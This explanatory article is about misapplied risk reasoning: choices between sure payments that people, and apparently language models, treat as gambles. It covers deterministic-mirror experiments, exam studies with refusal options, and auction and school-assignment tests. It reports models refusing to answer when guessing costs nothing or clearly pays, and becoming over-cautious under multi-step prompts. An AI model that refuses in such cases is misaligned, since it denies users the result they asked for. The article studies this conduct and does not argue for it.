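# How prompt wording leads language models to see risk in decisions that have none

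## Decisions with risk and decisions without it

Misapplied risk reasoning is choosing an option because of risk, safety or uncertainty when the decision involves no risk, or when its risk cannot change which option is best. People do this, and so can language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, a model choosing between two guaranteed payments may recommend the smaller one because it "avoids uncertainty". The wording of the request can cause this. Percentages, warnings and instructions to be careful are common in descriptions of gambles and hazards, and a model may respond to them by discussing risk even when the decision involves none. People now use models to make real decisions, and such caution doesn't help a user who wants the larger payment.

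The word "risk" has two senses that are easily confused. In ordinary speech, a risk is something bad that may or may not happen. In decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), a person decides "under risk" when she knows the probability of each outcome, and "under uncertainty" when she knows the probabilities only in part or not at all. The possible outcomes don't have to be bad. A free ticket that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails carries risk in this sense, even though its holder cannot lose money. A parking fine of a fixed amount harms the driver but carries no risk.

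Research on language models uses "risk" in both senses. An economist who calls a model risk-averse means that it avoids uncertain payoffs. When a model declines a question about cleaning products as "too risky", the word refers to possible harm, and the conversation may not involve a bet.

### One choice in two versions

Suppose someone can choose between $23 for sure and a gamble with an 80% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of nothing. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The gamble's expected value is 0.8 × $30 + 0.2 × $0 = $24, so over many rounds it would pay about $1 more per round than the sure option. A person who chooses by expected value alone is risk-neutral and takes the gamble.

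Many sensible people would take the $23. They give up a dollar on average to avoid a one-in-five chance of getting nothing. Economists call this risk aversion, which means preferring a sure amount to a gamble of equal or higher expected value. They usually represent it with a utility function u, which describes how much each sum of money is worth to the chooser. She compares u(23) with 0.8 × u(30) + 0.2 × u(0). If u is the square root, so that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, the sure payment scores 4.80 and the gamble 4.38. She would take any sure sum above $19.20 over the gamble, and economists call that threshold the gamble's certainty equivalent. Someone whose utility function is close enough to a straight line would take the gamble, and neither person is making a mistake.

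If the choice is instead between $23 for sure and 0.8 × $30 for sure, the 0.8 is a multiplier rather than a probability, and the second option pays $24 every time. For anyone who prefers more money to less, u(24) is greater than u(23), however u curves. Taking the $23 "to be safe" is therefore an error that costs $1. The example is slightly adapted from *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), which gave people lotteries alongside sure payments that looked like them.

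The guaranteed version is a risk-free task because each option leads to one known outcome, so attitudes to risk are irrelevant to the choice. Bad reasoning can still produce the right answer. If the first payment were $25 instead of $23, a person who took it "to be safe" would get the larger sum by luck. The choice alone therefore cannot show whether someone reasoned about a risk that was not there.

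Some decisions involve chance but are risk-irrelevant, meaning that the same option is best whatever a person's attitude to risk. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 86 people to choose between two such options. The first was a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The second was a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750. The odds are identical and the second option is $10 better whether the person wins or loses, so cautious and risk-seeking people alike should prefer it. All 86 respondents chose it.

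They had also put the same alternatives to another 150 people as two separate decisions, one between a sure gain and a gamble, the other between a sure loss and a gamble. Of these people, 73% picked the pair that adds up to the inferior option, and only 3% picked the pair that adds up to the better one. Each decision prompts a feeling about risk that is reasonable enough on its own, but together these feelings lead people to a combination that nobody chooses when shown the totals.

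### Framing effects and prospect theory

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same facts differently. In Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example, respondents chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group saw the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of that group chose the certain option.

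The effect has held up well. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems, in which 63% chose the sure option when outcomes were worded as gains and 41% when they were worded as losses. But the gamble in these problems is real. A person can defensibly choose either programme, though it is hard to defend switching when only the words change. Framing experiments are therefore evidence of how wording affects choices when the risk is real and constant, and they do not by themselves show that anyone sees risk in a decision that has none.

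The leading explanation is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed as a description of how people choose. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. Each further dollar counts for less as the gain or loss grows, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. People also replace probabilities with decision weights, which overstate small chances and understate moderate and large ones, making sure gains especially attractive. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, 80% of respondents preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, whose expected value is 3,200. The choice between $23 for sure and an 80% chance of $30 has the same structure. On the typical value curve that Kühberger reports, a gain of x dollars has the value x to the power 0.88. This makes $23 worth about 79% as much as $30, so a person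 who gives the 80% chance a decision weight below 0.79 will prefer the sure payment. The evidence for losses is weaker. In the replication study *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, 84% were risk-averse over gains and 56% over losses, so risk aversion fell as predicted, but the majority still did not choose the gamble.

When $23 and $24 are both guaranteed gains, any value function that rises with money assigns $24 the higher value. Prospect theory can therefore explain choosing the $23 only if the chooser has mistaken the guaranteed $24 for a gamble or is treating it as one.

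### Four explanations for one answer

A model that answers "I would take the $23, to be safe" may be doing any of four things, two of which are not faults.

The model may have failed to see that there is no risk. In that case, it reads the 0.8 as a probability, mistakes the second option for a bet on $30, and applies a caution that would be reasonable if the bet existed. Bernheim and colleagues call this recognition failure when people do it; misapplied risk reasoning is the wider term. They also consider someone who knows that both payments are certain but judges the formula as if it were a lottery, to avoid multiplying.

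A model may also choose the $23 because it miscalculates. If it works out 0.8 × 30 as 22, it is right to prefer $23 to its own figure, and its remark about safety may not mean that it sees any risk. Doubt about correct arithmetic is a harder case. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that some people who understand the guaranteed version still lean towards the payment that needs no calculation, because they do not trust their own sums. Their doubt is real, but it is about their own ability rather than the payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of someone who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous. She is uncertain but runs no risk of poisoning, because the snakes have no poison. Giving up a dollar to avoid a possible mistake might be prudent for a long compound-interest calculation, but it is hard to justify for 0.8 × 30.

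When the prompt contains a real gamble, the same sentence expresses an attitude to risk and is not a mistake. Models do have such attitudes, or at least choose as if they did. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and sure amounts from 5 to 15, and looked for the sure amount at which each model switched, known as its certainty equivalent. For OpenAI's full-size models, this rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.49 with GPT-5.6, which they count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models of 2026. A model choosing on somebody's behalf ought to follow that person's attitude to risk, so whether such caution is welcome depends on the user. In the guaranteed version, the user's attitude to risk doesn't matter, because cautious and adventurous users alike are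 better off with $24.

Lastly, the model may reasonably have inferred a risk that the prompt left unstated. Suppose the second option pays 0.8 × $30 "once the buyer's cheque clears". The multiplication still gives $24, but the cheque could bounce, and a careful adviser would say so. Readers often fill gaps like this, and some researchers think they do it in the disease problem. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean at least 200, which makes the certain option better than the gamble. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested complete descriptions on 1,697 American adults, using the disease problem and three other scenarios. With the usual descriptions, participants chose the gamble 24% of the time when outcomes were worded as gains and 48% when they were worded as losses.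 With every outcome spelled out, the figures were 25% and 35%. Incomplete wording may therefore account for a good part of the classic effect, though DeKay's data also fit other explanations, and a ten-point gap remained with complete descriptions.

A fair test of a model has to state any facts that would rule out risk. If the prompt says that both payments are certain, a worry about bouncing cheques contradicts it, but without that statement the worry may be good judgement. Prompts with warnings fall in between, because a warning can be evidence of a danger or just boilerplate, and telling which requires a closer look at the prompt.

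Asking the model exactly what the second option can pay often helps separate the explanations. The answer "either $30 or nothing" points to recognition failure, and "$22" points to bad arithmetic. If the model answers "$24, if the buyer pays", it has inferred that the buyer might not pay, and one can check that inference against the prompt. A model that answers "$24, guaranteed" but still chooses the $23 has understood the task and is basing its choice on something other than the payoffs. However, a model's answer to a later question is not proof of how it reached the earlier one.

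### Prompts and repeated runs

A prompt is all the text a model receives before it begins to answer. It includes the user's question, usually standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and often documents or earlier parts of the conversation. The user may never see some of this text. An instruction to "prioritise safety", written for medical questions, is still part of the prompt when somebody asks about $23 and $24.

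The same prompt can also give different answers on different occasions. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, then repeats the process with that piece added. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely piece, while at 1.0 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Early draws matter most because the rest of the answer has to fit them. For example, an answer that happens to open with "The safer choice" will probably go on to argue that one option is safer.

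Some models' answers vary much more than others' when the same prompt is repeated. Mikaelson and colleagues gave the models each choice 50 times at temperature 1.0, and measured variation between identical runs separately from variation between rewordings. Across identical runs, the certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens for Claude Opus 5, compared with less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. These figures come from real gambles, but models sample their answers in the same random way when the question is about guaranteed payments.

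This means that a single answer to each prompt is almost useless for studying the effect of wording. Suppose a model takes the guaranteed $24 in 90% of runs under a plain wording and in 70% under a wording full of cautions. The cautions triple the error rate, from 10% to 30%, but a researcher who ran each prompt once would get the same choice from both about two times in three and see no effect.

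## Experiments with people on sure payments that look like gambles

To isolate misapplied risk reasoning in experiments with people, economists take a gamble and change the payment rule to remove the risk, leaving the rest of the description almost unchanged. If people still choose as they did with the gamble, actual risk cannot be the cause. Researchers have argued since 2024 about what the cause is.

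### Deterministic mirrors

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, showed people sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 held nothing. Under the lottery rule, a participant received the contents of one box opened at random, which gave a 90% chance of $25. Under the other rule, the participant received the average of all 100 boxes, which was always $22.50. Oprea calls the second version a deterministic mirror, meaning a sure payment described in the format of a lottery.

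Participants valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors with a price list. Each row offered a choice between the boxes and a plain sum of money, and the sum changed by about a dollar from row to row. The row where a participant switched from the boxes to the plain sum showed what the boxes were worth to her. Unlike a lottery, a mirror has a single correct valuation. Someone who values the $22.50 mirror at $18 would accept $19 in its place and lose $3.50.

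People usually value lotteries in what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. They value an unlikely gain above its expected value and a likely gain below it, and they avoid risk when a loss is unlikely but take risks when a loss is likely. The 184 participants in Oprea's main experiment did this with both the lotteries and the mirrors, and the pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors. Loss aversion, the extra weight that people give to losses, was about 80% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. In one task, half the boxes added some amount to a participant's earnings and half took away $10. The mirror of that set guarantees a profit if the gain is even slightly above $10, but participants on average required a larger gain before they would accept it.

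Oprea attributes these results to complexity rather than to people seeing risk in the mirrors. He argues that both lotteries and mirrors take effort to value properly, and that people save effort by estimating. Those who departed furthest from expected value with lotteries tended to do so with mirrors too (the correlation was 0.62), and 75% of participants reported using the same or mostly similar strategies for both. Using 4 boxes instead of 100 made the arithmetic easier but changed the results little, so Oprea thinks the effort lies in setting up the problem rather than in the arithmetic. When he ran the experiment on students with five times the usual stakes, the fourfold pattern in mirrors fell to 82% of its strength in lotteries and loss aversion fell to 54%, as one would expect if people take more care when more money is at stake.

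On this account, a person who values the $22.50 mirror at $18 is making a rough guess, and her error only looks like risk aversion. The mirrors can show that people make cautious-looking choices when there is no risk, but not whether they were thinking about risk at the time.

### The dispute over confused participants

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed the data in 2025 and concluded that the experiment's design had confused people and so produced measurement error (Wu 2025, *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*). The instructions had included four comprehension questions on each payment rule. One asked for the chance of receiving $16 from a set in which half the boxes held $16 and half held nothing. For the mirror, the correct answer was zero, because the mirror always pays $8. Simonsohn wrote on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants got at least one question wrong. Among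 the 25% who got every question right, the median valuation of the mirrors matched their true value, but the lotteries still showed the usual pattern.

Confusion could have produced Oprea's result in two ways. Some participants probably mistook the mirrors for lotteries, which would be recognition failure. Others may have answered carelessly, in which case the price list alone would have created the pattern. Random answers tend to fall near the middle of the list, which is too high for a mirror worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50. Some answers did look careless. Data Colada reports that 21% of participants gave incoherent valuations, such as a higher price for 10% of $25 than for 90% of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even participants with no comprehension errors did so 12.4% of the time.

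Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected to the use of medians. Suppose six people value a $2.50 mirror correctly and four value it at $8. The median is $2.50, which suggests no error, but the mean is $4.70. In Oprea's data, the mean valuations of error-free participants still departed from the true values in the direction prospect theory describes, as did about three-quarters of individual errors. He also argued that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants rather than test them. Participants could retry until they were right, and their error rate fell by more than half between the first mirror question and the last. Only 46% of the mistakes on those questions were consistent with confusing a mirror with a lottery.

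Both statistics are correct, since most people who answered every question correctly also valued the mirrors correctly, while a minority erred in a consistent direction. But careless answers on a price list would err in the same direction, so that direction does not show what the minority was thinking. A plain choice between two options avoids this problem, because random answers move the result towards 50:50. Wu ran such an experiment, and Data Colada reports that people took more chances on unlikely gains than on likely ones when they faced lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

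Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that sure payments can produce these patterns but disputes what Oprea infers from them. Oprea presents his findings as a challenge to the view that prospect theory describes real preferences about risk. Wakker replies that Kahneman and Tversky never thought the patterns were rational or unique to risk. They based the theory partly on general facts about perception, such as the way people judge brightness or temperature by changes from what they are used to. If the same distortions affect how people judge sure amounts, that supports the theory. A person may therefore also undervalue a mirror by misjudging the size of the numbers, without seeing any risk in it.

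### Asking people what they think they will be paid

The dispute was hard to settle because Oprea's participants had not stated, for each task, what they believed each option would pay. Bernheim and colleagues asked their participants to do this. In their main experiment, 999 American participants each made 20 choices between two bags of coloured tickets. In the risky tasks, different colours could carry different prizes, and participants received the prize on one ticket drawn from the bag they chose. In the risk-free tasks, a bag could still hold several colours, but every ticket in it paid the same amount, sometimes written as a formula such as 0.8 × $30.

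The choice between $23 and a guaranteed $24 has this form. The plain sum was $1 less than the formula's result in half of the tasks and $1 more in the other half. A participant who always took the larger payment would pick the plain sum 50% of the time, so picking it more often indicates a preference for the option that looks safe. In a second type of task, the experimenters multiplied both payments by 0.2 and wrote both as formulas, so both options required calculation.

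Participants also filled in a table for each option with the odds of drawing each colour and its payment. The tables help distinguish failing to recognise a sure payment from bad arithmetic, because a participant who lists different payments for the colours in a risk-free bag has described it as a gamble. A third of the participants filled in the tables after making all their choices. The others filled them in immediately before each choice, and about half of this group could collect a bonus only if their table was correct.

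| Group | Chose the plain sum, risk-free tasks | Chose the smaller payment, risk-free tasks | Chose the sure sum, risky tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 64% | 24% | 76% |
| Tables before each choice | 55% | 11% | 74% |
| Of these, table described a gamble | 71% | 35% | – |
| Of these, table described no gamble | 53% | 7% | – |
| Red-box reminder | 56% | 20% | 77% |
| Oprea-style tickets, no reminder | 60% | 31% | 78% |
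| Oprea-style tickets, reminder | 53% | 27% | 76% |

The first and third columns cover tasks with one plain sum, while the error rates also include tasks in which both payments needed calculating. When people did not fill in the tables first, they leaned towards the plain sum about half as much in risk-free tasks as in real gambles. Filling in the tables first removed most of this lean in the risk-free tasks and more than halved the error rate, but made almost no difference to choices in the gambles.

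Recognition failures occurred in 12% of the risk-free tasks for which participants filled in tables beforehand. In those cases, people chose the plain sum 71% of the time, close to the 74% for real gambles. They had mistaken the task for a gamble and applied their usual caution. They were probably not being inattentive, because they spent longer on these tables than on others (93 seconds against 71). Participants whose tables contained other mistakes chose the smaller payment almost as often as those with recognition failures (33% of the time), but they chose the plain sum only 55% of the time. Recognition failure therefore explains the lean towards the plain sum better than it explains how often people chose wrongly. The rates imply that only about four in ten wrong choices came with a table describing a gamble.

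The tables also missed some errors. In about a quarter of wrong choices, the participant had filled in the tables perfectly and still took the smaller payment. Asking people how confident they feel is not a good substitute for the tables. Bernheim and colleagues found that when participants were less than fully confident about a gamble, they most often blamed the uncertain payment, which does not necessarily mean that they doubted their decision. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, asked 206 people a follow-up question and found that, in about three-quarters of such cases, the uncertain payment had made people unsure which option was best. This disagreement is about real gambles, but it shows that a low confidence rating is hard to interpret.

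### The "no risk" reminder

Bernheim and colleagues also tested whether telling people that there was no risk would help. They recruited 300 new participants and showed them a red box with every risk-free task. The box began "Remember, this task DOES NOT INVOLVE ANY RISK" and explained that all the tickets in a bag gave the same payment. These participants chose the plain sum 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the main experiment when the tables came last. Their choices between gambles hardly changed. However, the experimenters also put all the gambles in one block and all the sure payments in another, and dropped the tables, so the box may not account for the whole difference.

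A further experiment with 1,200 people came closer to Oprea's design. The bags looked the same in both kinds of task, which differed only in whether participants received the amount on one ticket or the total of all the tickets divided by 100. With a "no risk" reminder and some clearer instructions, the share choosing the plain sum in risk-free tasks fell from 60% to 53%, but the error rate fell only from 31% to 27%. The reminder largely stopped people from leaning towards the safe-looking option, but many still failed to find the larger payment.

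### Confusion, shortcuts, bad arithmetic or doubt

Bernheim and colleagues compared several explanations for why choices between sure payments can resemble choices between gambles. Recognition failure has the best support. The evidence from the tables and the reminders favors it, and the lean toward the plain sum appeared mainly among people who had made comprehension errors. In the Oprea-style experiment, these participants chose the plain sum 58% of the time, compared with 49% for participants who had made no such errors.

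Oprea attributes comprehension errors largely to low effort, and points out that in his data the people who made more of them departed further from expected value with lotteries. Bernheim and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction. Their participants who made comprehension errors chose the sure sum over a gamble 75% of the time, compared with 81% for those who made none. In the main experiment, errors in the practice tables also predicted later recognition failures, even though participants had received corrections. The two datasets conflict on the role of effort, but the second gives little reason to think that feedback had removed the confusion.

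The tables mostly rule out the alternative explanation that people misunderstood both kinds of task in the same way. Participants described 89% of the gambles correctly and were, if anything, more cautious in those cases.

Shortcuts, such as knowingly judging the formula as if it were a lottery, may explain some of the remaining errors. In the Oprea-style experiment, 26% of participants said they had used a shortcut on the sure-payment tasks, and they chose the plain sum 61% of the time, compared with 54% for the rest. The researchers used ChatGPT-5 Pro to sort the descriptions of these shortcuts, and participants whose descriptions mentioned risk had chosen the plain sum 72% of the time. One wrote that the other bag's many $0 tickets made it more likely that she would "end up with nothing", although the rule guaranteed her the average. Every participant whose description mentioned risk had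 also made a comprehension error on the risk-free tasks, so many of them had probably failed to recognize that the payment was certain.

The data do not support the idea that people use the same shortcut for gambles and sure payments. In the red-box experiment, 82% said they made calculations for the sure payments and only 48% for the gambles. In the Oprea-style experiment, people who reported using no shortcuts were about as cautious with gambles as people who reported using some.

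Arithmetic errors do not explain the lean either. When participants recognised that a task was risk-free, 88% of their tables contained no calculation errors. To test the effect of the remaining errors, the researchers simulated people who made the same miscalculations and always chose the payment they calculated to be larger. These simulated people chose the plain sum 52% of the time. The errors were frequent enough to cause wrong choices, but did not bias those choices toward either option.

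There is modest support for the explanation that people doubt their own calculations. In an experiment with 375 people, researchers varied which payment appeared as a formula. When the second option was worth more, participants chose it 93% of the time if only the first option needed calculating, 87% if both did, and 84% if only the second did. People seem to value an amount less when they have to work it out themselves. But when the first option was worth more, it made almost no difference which payment appeared as a formula.

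### From people to language models

Researchers can use much of this method to test models. They can keep the numbers and layout of a gamble but change the payment rule, and make the plain sum the right answer exactly half of the time. They can also ask what each option pays, and add or remove a statement that nothing is uncertain. The order of the questions matters, because people who described the payments first made fewer than half as many errors as those who described them last. A model may also choose better after writing out both payments.

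However, the human results, including the 12% rate of recognition failure, are not evidence about models. Participants in the main experiment spent about 35 minutes on it for $7.50 and a small chance of a bonus. They could skim the instructions, get tired or avoid multiplying, and the leading explanations for their errors depend on such things. A current model can multiply 0.8 by 30 without comparable effort. It might still misread a sure payment for a reason that doesn't apply to people, such as having seen percentages and prizes together mostly in descriptions of gambles in its training text. Participants who fill in a table also report what they believe, but a table filled in by a model may be a poor indication of how it chooses.

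The 2026 project *Clearing up confusion without biasing the subject* used language models to explain the lottery and mirror rules in Oprea's experiment to simulated participants. In the recommended set-up, fewer than 0.2% of replies misstated a rule. The project did not ask its models to make the choices themselves, so a model that can explain why a mirror always pays its average might still undervalue one.

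## Tests of models where risk cannot change the right answer

A search found no experiments that gave language models deterministic mirrors, which are sure payments that Oprea described in the format of lotteries. Studies of gambles may already contain usable data. Holt and Laury's price list, a standard test of risk attitudes, ends with a row in which both payments are certain, so anyone who has run it on models could check how often the models chose the smaller payment.

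So far, the most direct evidence comes mainly from risk-irrelevant tasks, where the best option is the same for every attitude to risk. The easiest of these is a choice between two gambles where one clearly stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach every level of payoff and more likely to reach some. Tversky and Kahneman's pair of gambles with identical odds is an example.

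Models seem to choose well when risk cannot change the right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it covers respected stochastic dominance when choosing between portfolios. However, adding a third option that was strictly worse than another on the menu changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two. Attitudes to risk give no reason for this shift, and the shift does not show that the models were reasoning about risk. Most of the downloadable models also tended to favour the first option, so the layout of the menu may have caused the shift.

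### When a model should answer and when it should refuse

An exam that lets models refuse questions is a harder test, because the model has to work out from the scoring rule whether risk matters. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave models four-option multiple-choice questions and stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. (This is not the Wu in the dispute over mirrors.) The prompt told the model to score as high as possible, write out its reasoning, and then give the letter of an answer or N to refuse.

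Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, and let r_cor, r_inc and r_ref be the payoffs for a right answer, an incorrect answer and a refusal. On average, answering earns p × r_cor + (1 − p) × r_inc, while refusing earns r_ref. Answering is better when

p × r_cor + (1 − p) × r_inc > r_ref

Subtracting r_inc from both sides and dividing by r_cor − r_inc, which is positive because right answers pay more than wrong ones, gives

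p > (r_ref − r_inc) / (r_cor − r_inc)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 8 and a refusal earns nothing, the threshold is 8/9, so the model should answer only when it is more than about 89% confident. If a wrong answer loses nothing, the threshold is (0 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0, and the model should always answer. This holds however cautious the model is, because an answer earns either 0 or 1 and so can never score lower than a refusal, which earns 0.

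The reverse rule gives nothing for a right answer and takes away a point for a wrong one. Answering then never has a higher expected score than refusing, and the two are equal only if the model is certain to be right. Both rules make the exam risk-irrelevant.

Other scoring rules leave some real risk. If a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1, even a random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.25 points on average. Always answering therefore gives the highest expected score, but the model may still lose a point. A model that refuses fails to follow the instruction to score as high as possible, although someone who hated losing points might have a reason to refuse.

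### Refusing when an answer costs nothing

A later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess* reports how often three models from 2024 refused to answer exam questions under six scoring rules. A refusal always scored zero. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level problems in biology, physics and chemistry. In a control experiment, the models instead chose whether to open one of four boxes.

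| Points for right / wrong | Confidence needed | GPT-4o refused: exam / boxes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused: exam / boxes | Gemini 1.5 Pro refused: exam / boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | 100% | 7% / 99% | 42% / 93% | 6% / 98% |
| 1 / −8 | 89% | 6% / 100% | 22% / 97% | 5% / 99% |
| 1 / −4 | 80% | 4% / 100% | 16% / 98% | 4% / 99% |
| 4 / −1 | 20% | 4% / 4% | 6% / 2% | 5% / 8% |
| 8 / −1 | 11% | 3% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 3% / 5% |
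| 1 / 0 | 0% | 1% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 2% / 0% |

When wrong answers carried no penalty, the models refused only 1% or 2% of the exam questions. Some of those refusals may have had nothing to do with risk. For example, a model might refuse because the value it calculates matches none of the four options.

The models far more often made the opposite error, answering when an answer could only lose them points. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, they still answered between 58% and 94% of the questions. They had little reason to be certain, because their scores under a plain exam prompt imply that they got only a little over half of the GPQA questions right. Excessive caution is therefore a poor description of these models, since they mostly answered whatever the scoring rule.

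The researchers read 100 of the exam outputs by hand and found expected-value calculations in only four, all of them correct. In the rest, the model weighed the payoffs without calculating expected value. In one output, it gave its confidence as 95%, with 1 point to gain and 8 to lose, and concluded that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain. By its own figures, answering was worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points, compared with zero for refusing. The risk in this example is real, but the output shows how a large penalty can lead a model to discuss loss instead of doing a simple calculation.

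The control experiment, called pure gambling, removed the exam question and kept the payoffs. One box held a prize and three were empty, and the researchers worded the prompt in 100 different ways. This time, 95 of 100 sampled outputs included an expected-value calculation. All three models always opened a box when an empty one carried no penalty, and they almost always declined when even the prize was worth nothing. The models generally did better than they had with exam questions, but Gemini 1.5 Pro refused slightly more often with boxes under two of the rules that favour guessing.

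Poor arithmetic therefore explains little of the exam result. With the boxes, the models also did not have to judge their own confidence, because the chance of a prize was always one in four. But that difference cannot explain refusals when wrong answers carry no penalty, since any level of confidence is then enough to justify answering. The best explanation is that the models largely ignored the scoring instruction when given a science question. Misapplied risk reasoning could account for at most the 1% to 2% of refusals when there was no penalty.

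### Stating the payoffs and splitting the task into steps

Wu and colleagues also compared exam prompts that stated the payoffs with prompts that did not. They tested six models on GPQA and two additional question sets, one of medical licensing questions and one covering 57 subjects. A model that answered everything correctly scored 1, and penalties could make scores negative. This comparison did not include the rule with no penalty for wrong answers.

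When guessing gained points on average, stating the payoffs lowered the models' average scores by between 0.002 and 0.010. When wrong answers lost 4 or 8 points, it raised them by between 0.018 and 0.190. Unnecessary caution therefore did very little harm. But the prompt without payoffs also left out the option to refuse, so the small losses could come from either the mention of penalties or the option to refuse.

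The proposed remedy was to separate three skills that the exam requires at once: answering the question, estimating confidence and comparing expected payoffs. Listing the three steps in a single prompt changed little. Using a separate prompt for each step, with each result passed to the next, helped much more when penalties were high. On GPQA with an 8-point penalty, the average score was −3.47 when the prompt stated the payoffs, −3.43 with the steps in a single prompt and −1.31 with separate prompts. Even the last score is worse than the zero a model would have scored by refusing every question.

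Separate prompts also made models too cautious when guessing was the better choice. Average scores were 0.020 to 0.046 lower than with the plain prompt, a larger drop than stating the payoffs caused. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, but the smaller GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.320 to 0.140 on GPQA when a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. The first of the three prompts was identical to the plain exam prompt, so the later steps, and the refusals they allowed, must have caused nearly all of the drop.

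Under the 8-point rule, refusing gives a better expected score only if the model puts its chance of being right below 11%, which is worse than picking a letter at random. In many of these refusals, therefore, the model either had unreasonably low confidence or ignored the calculation. They may be the study's clearest sign of unwarranted caution, though a wrong answer still lost a point.

These results may not hold for current models. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models are more likely to choose by expected value, and that some, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, hardly react to what a gamble is about. A model like that should guess when guessing carries no risk. But Claude Opus 5.5 refused very often in the same tests, which the researchers count as extreme risk aversion. Their tasks contained real gambles, so they cannot show what either model would do when a wrong answer carries no penalty.

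### Auctions and school places

Some auctions involve uncertainty that a bidder can ignore. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins the item but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $34 to a bidder. She wants to win if the highest rival bid is below $34, because she will pay less than the item is worth to her, and to lose if it is above $34. Bidding $34 gets her the result she wants in both cases, even though she doesn't know the other bids.

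In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid, so a bidder who values an item at $34 gains no protection by bidding less. If she bids $30 and the highest rival bid is $20, she pays $20, just as she would have with a bid of $34. If the highest rival bid is $32, she loses an item that she could have bought at a $2 profit. Bidding $38 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $34 and $38, and then she overpays. Bidding her true value is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever her rivals do. Her payoff is uncertain, but her attitude to risk doesn't affect what she should bid. It would in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid and a lower bid reduces the chance of winning but increases the profit from a win.

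Deferred acceptance, a procedure for assigning school places, has the same property. Students submit rankings, and each applies to her first choice. Every school keeps the applicant with the highest priority there and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices. A school can still drop an applicant it has kept if someone with higher priority applies later. A student rejected by her favourite school therefore has the same chance at her second choice as if she had applied there first, so she gains nothing by listing a less popular school first "to be safe".

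In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested both procedures on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, which they chose because these older models still make enough mistakes to study. Each auction had three bidders, with values drawn from $0 to $49. Under the standard rules, average bids ranged from about $0.50 below the bidder's value for Claude to $5.30 below it for Gemma. By contrast, people in similar experiments tend to bid too much. In the school task, the models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order, even though they only had to copy the student's preferences from the prompt.

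### How wording changed bids and rankings

The researchers then added text to the prompt while keeping the payment rule the same. In the gain wording, they told bidders that they could only gain money, which is true for anyone who bids no more than her value. In the loss wording, they gave bidders a starting sum and asked them to think about what they might lose. In an endowment wording, they described the payment as a deduction from money that the bidder already had. In other prompts, they assigned the model an attitude to risk, for example by telling it that it was risk-averse and would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10.

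The table shows the average distance between bid and value across the four models. The last column includes a correction because the researchers tested 20 wordings, some of which would probably appear to work by luck.

| Text added to the second-price auction | Average error without it | Average error with it | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | $3.13 | $3.06 | No |
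| Loss wording | $3.13 | $3.73 | No |
| Endowment wording | $3.13 | $4.00 | No |
| Risk-averse attitude | $3.20 | $4.71 | Yes |
| Risk-neutral attitude | $3.20 | $2.57 | No |
| Risk-seeking attitude | $3.20 | $3.49 | No |
| Question about what rivals will bid | $3.16 | $3.93 | Yes |
| Statement that the bid decides who wins, not the price | $3.20 | $1.95 | No |
| Outcomes of winning and losing set out | $3.20 | $1.29 | No |

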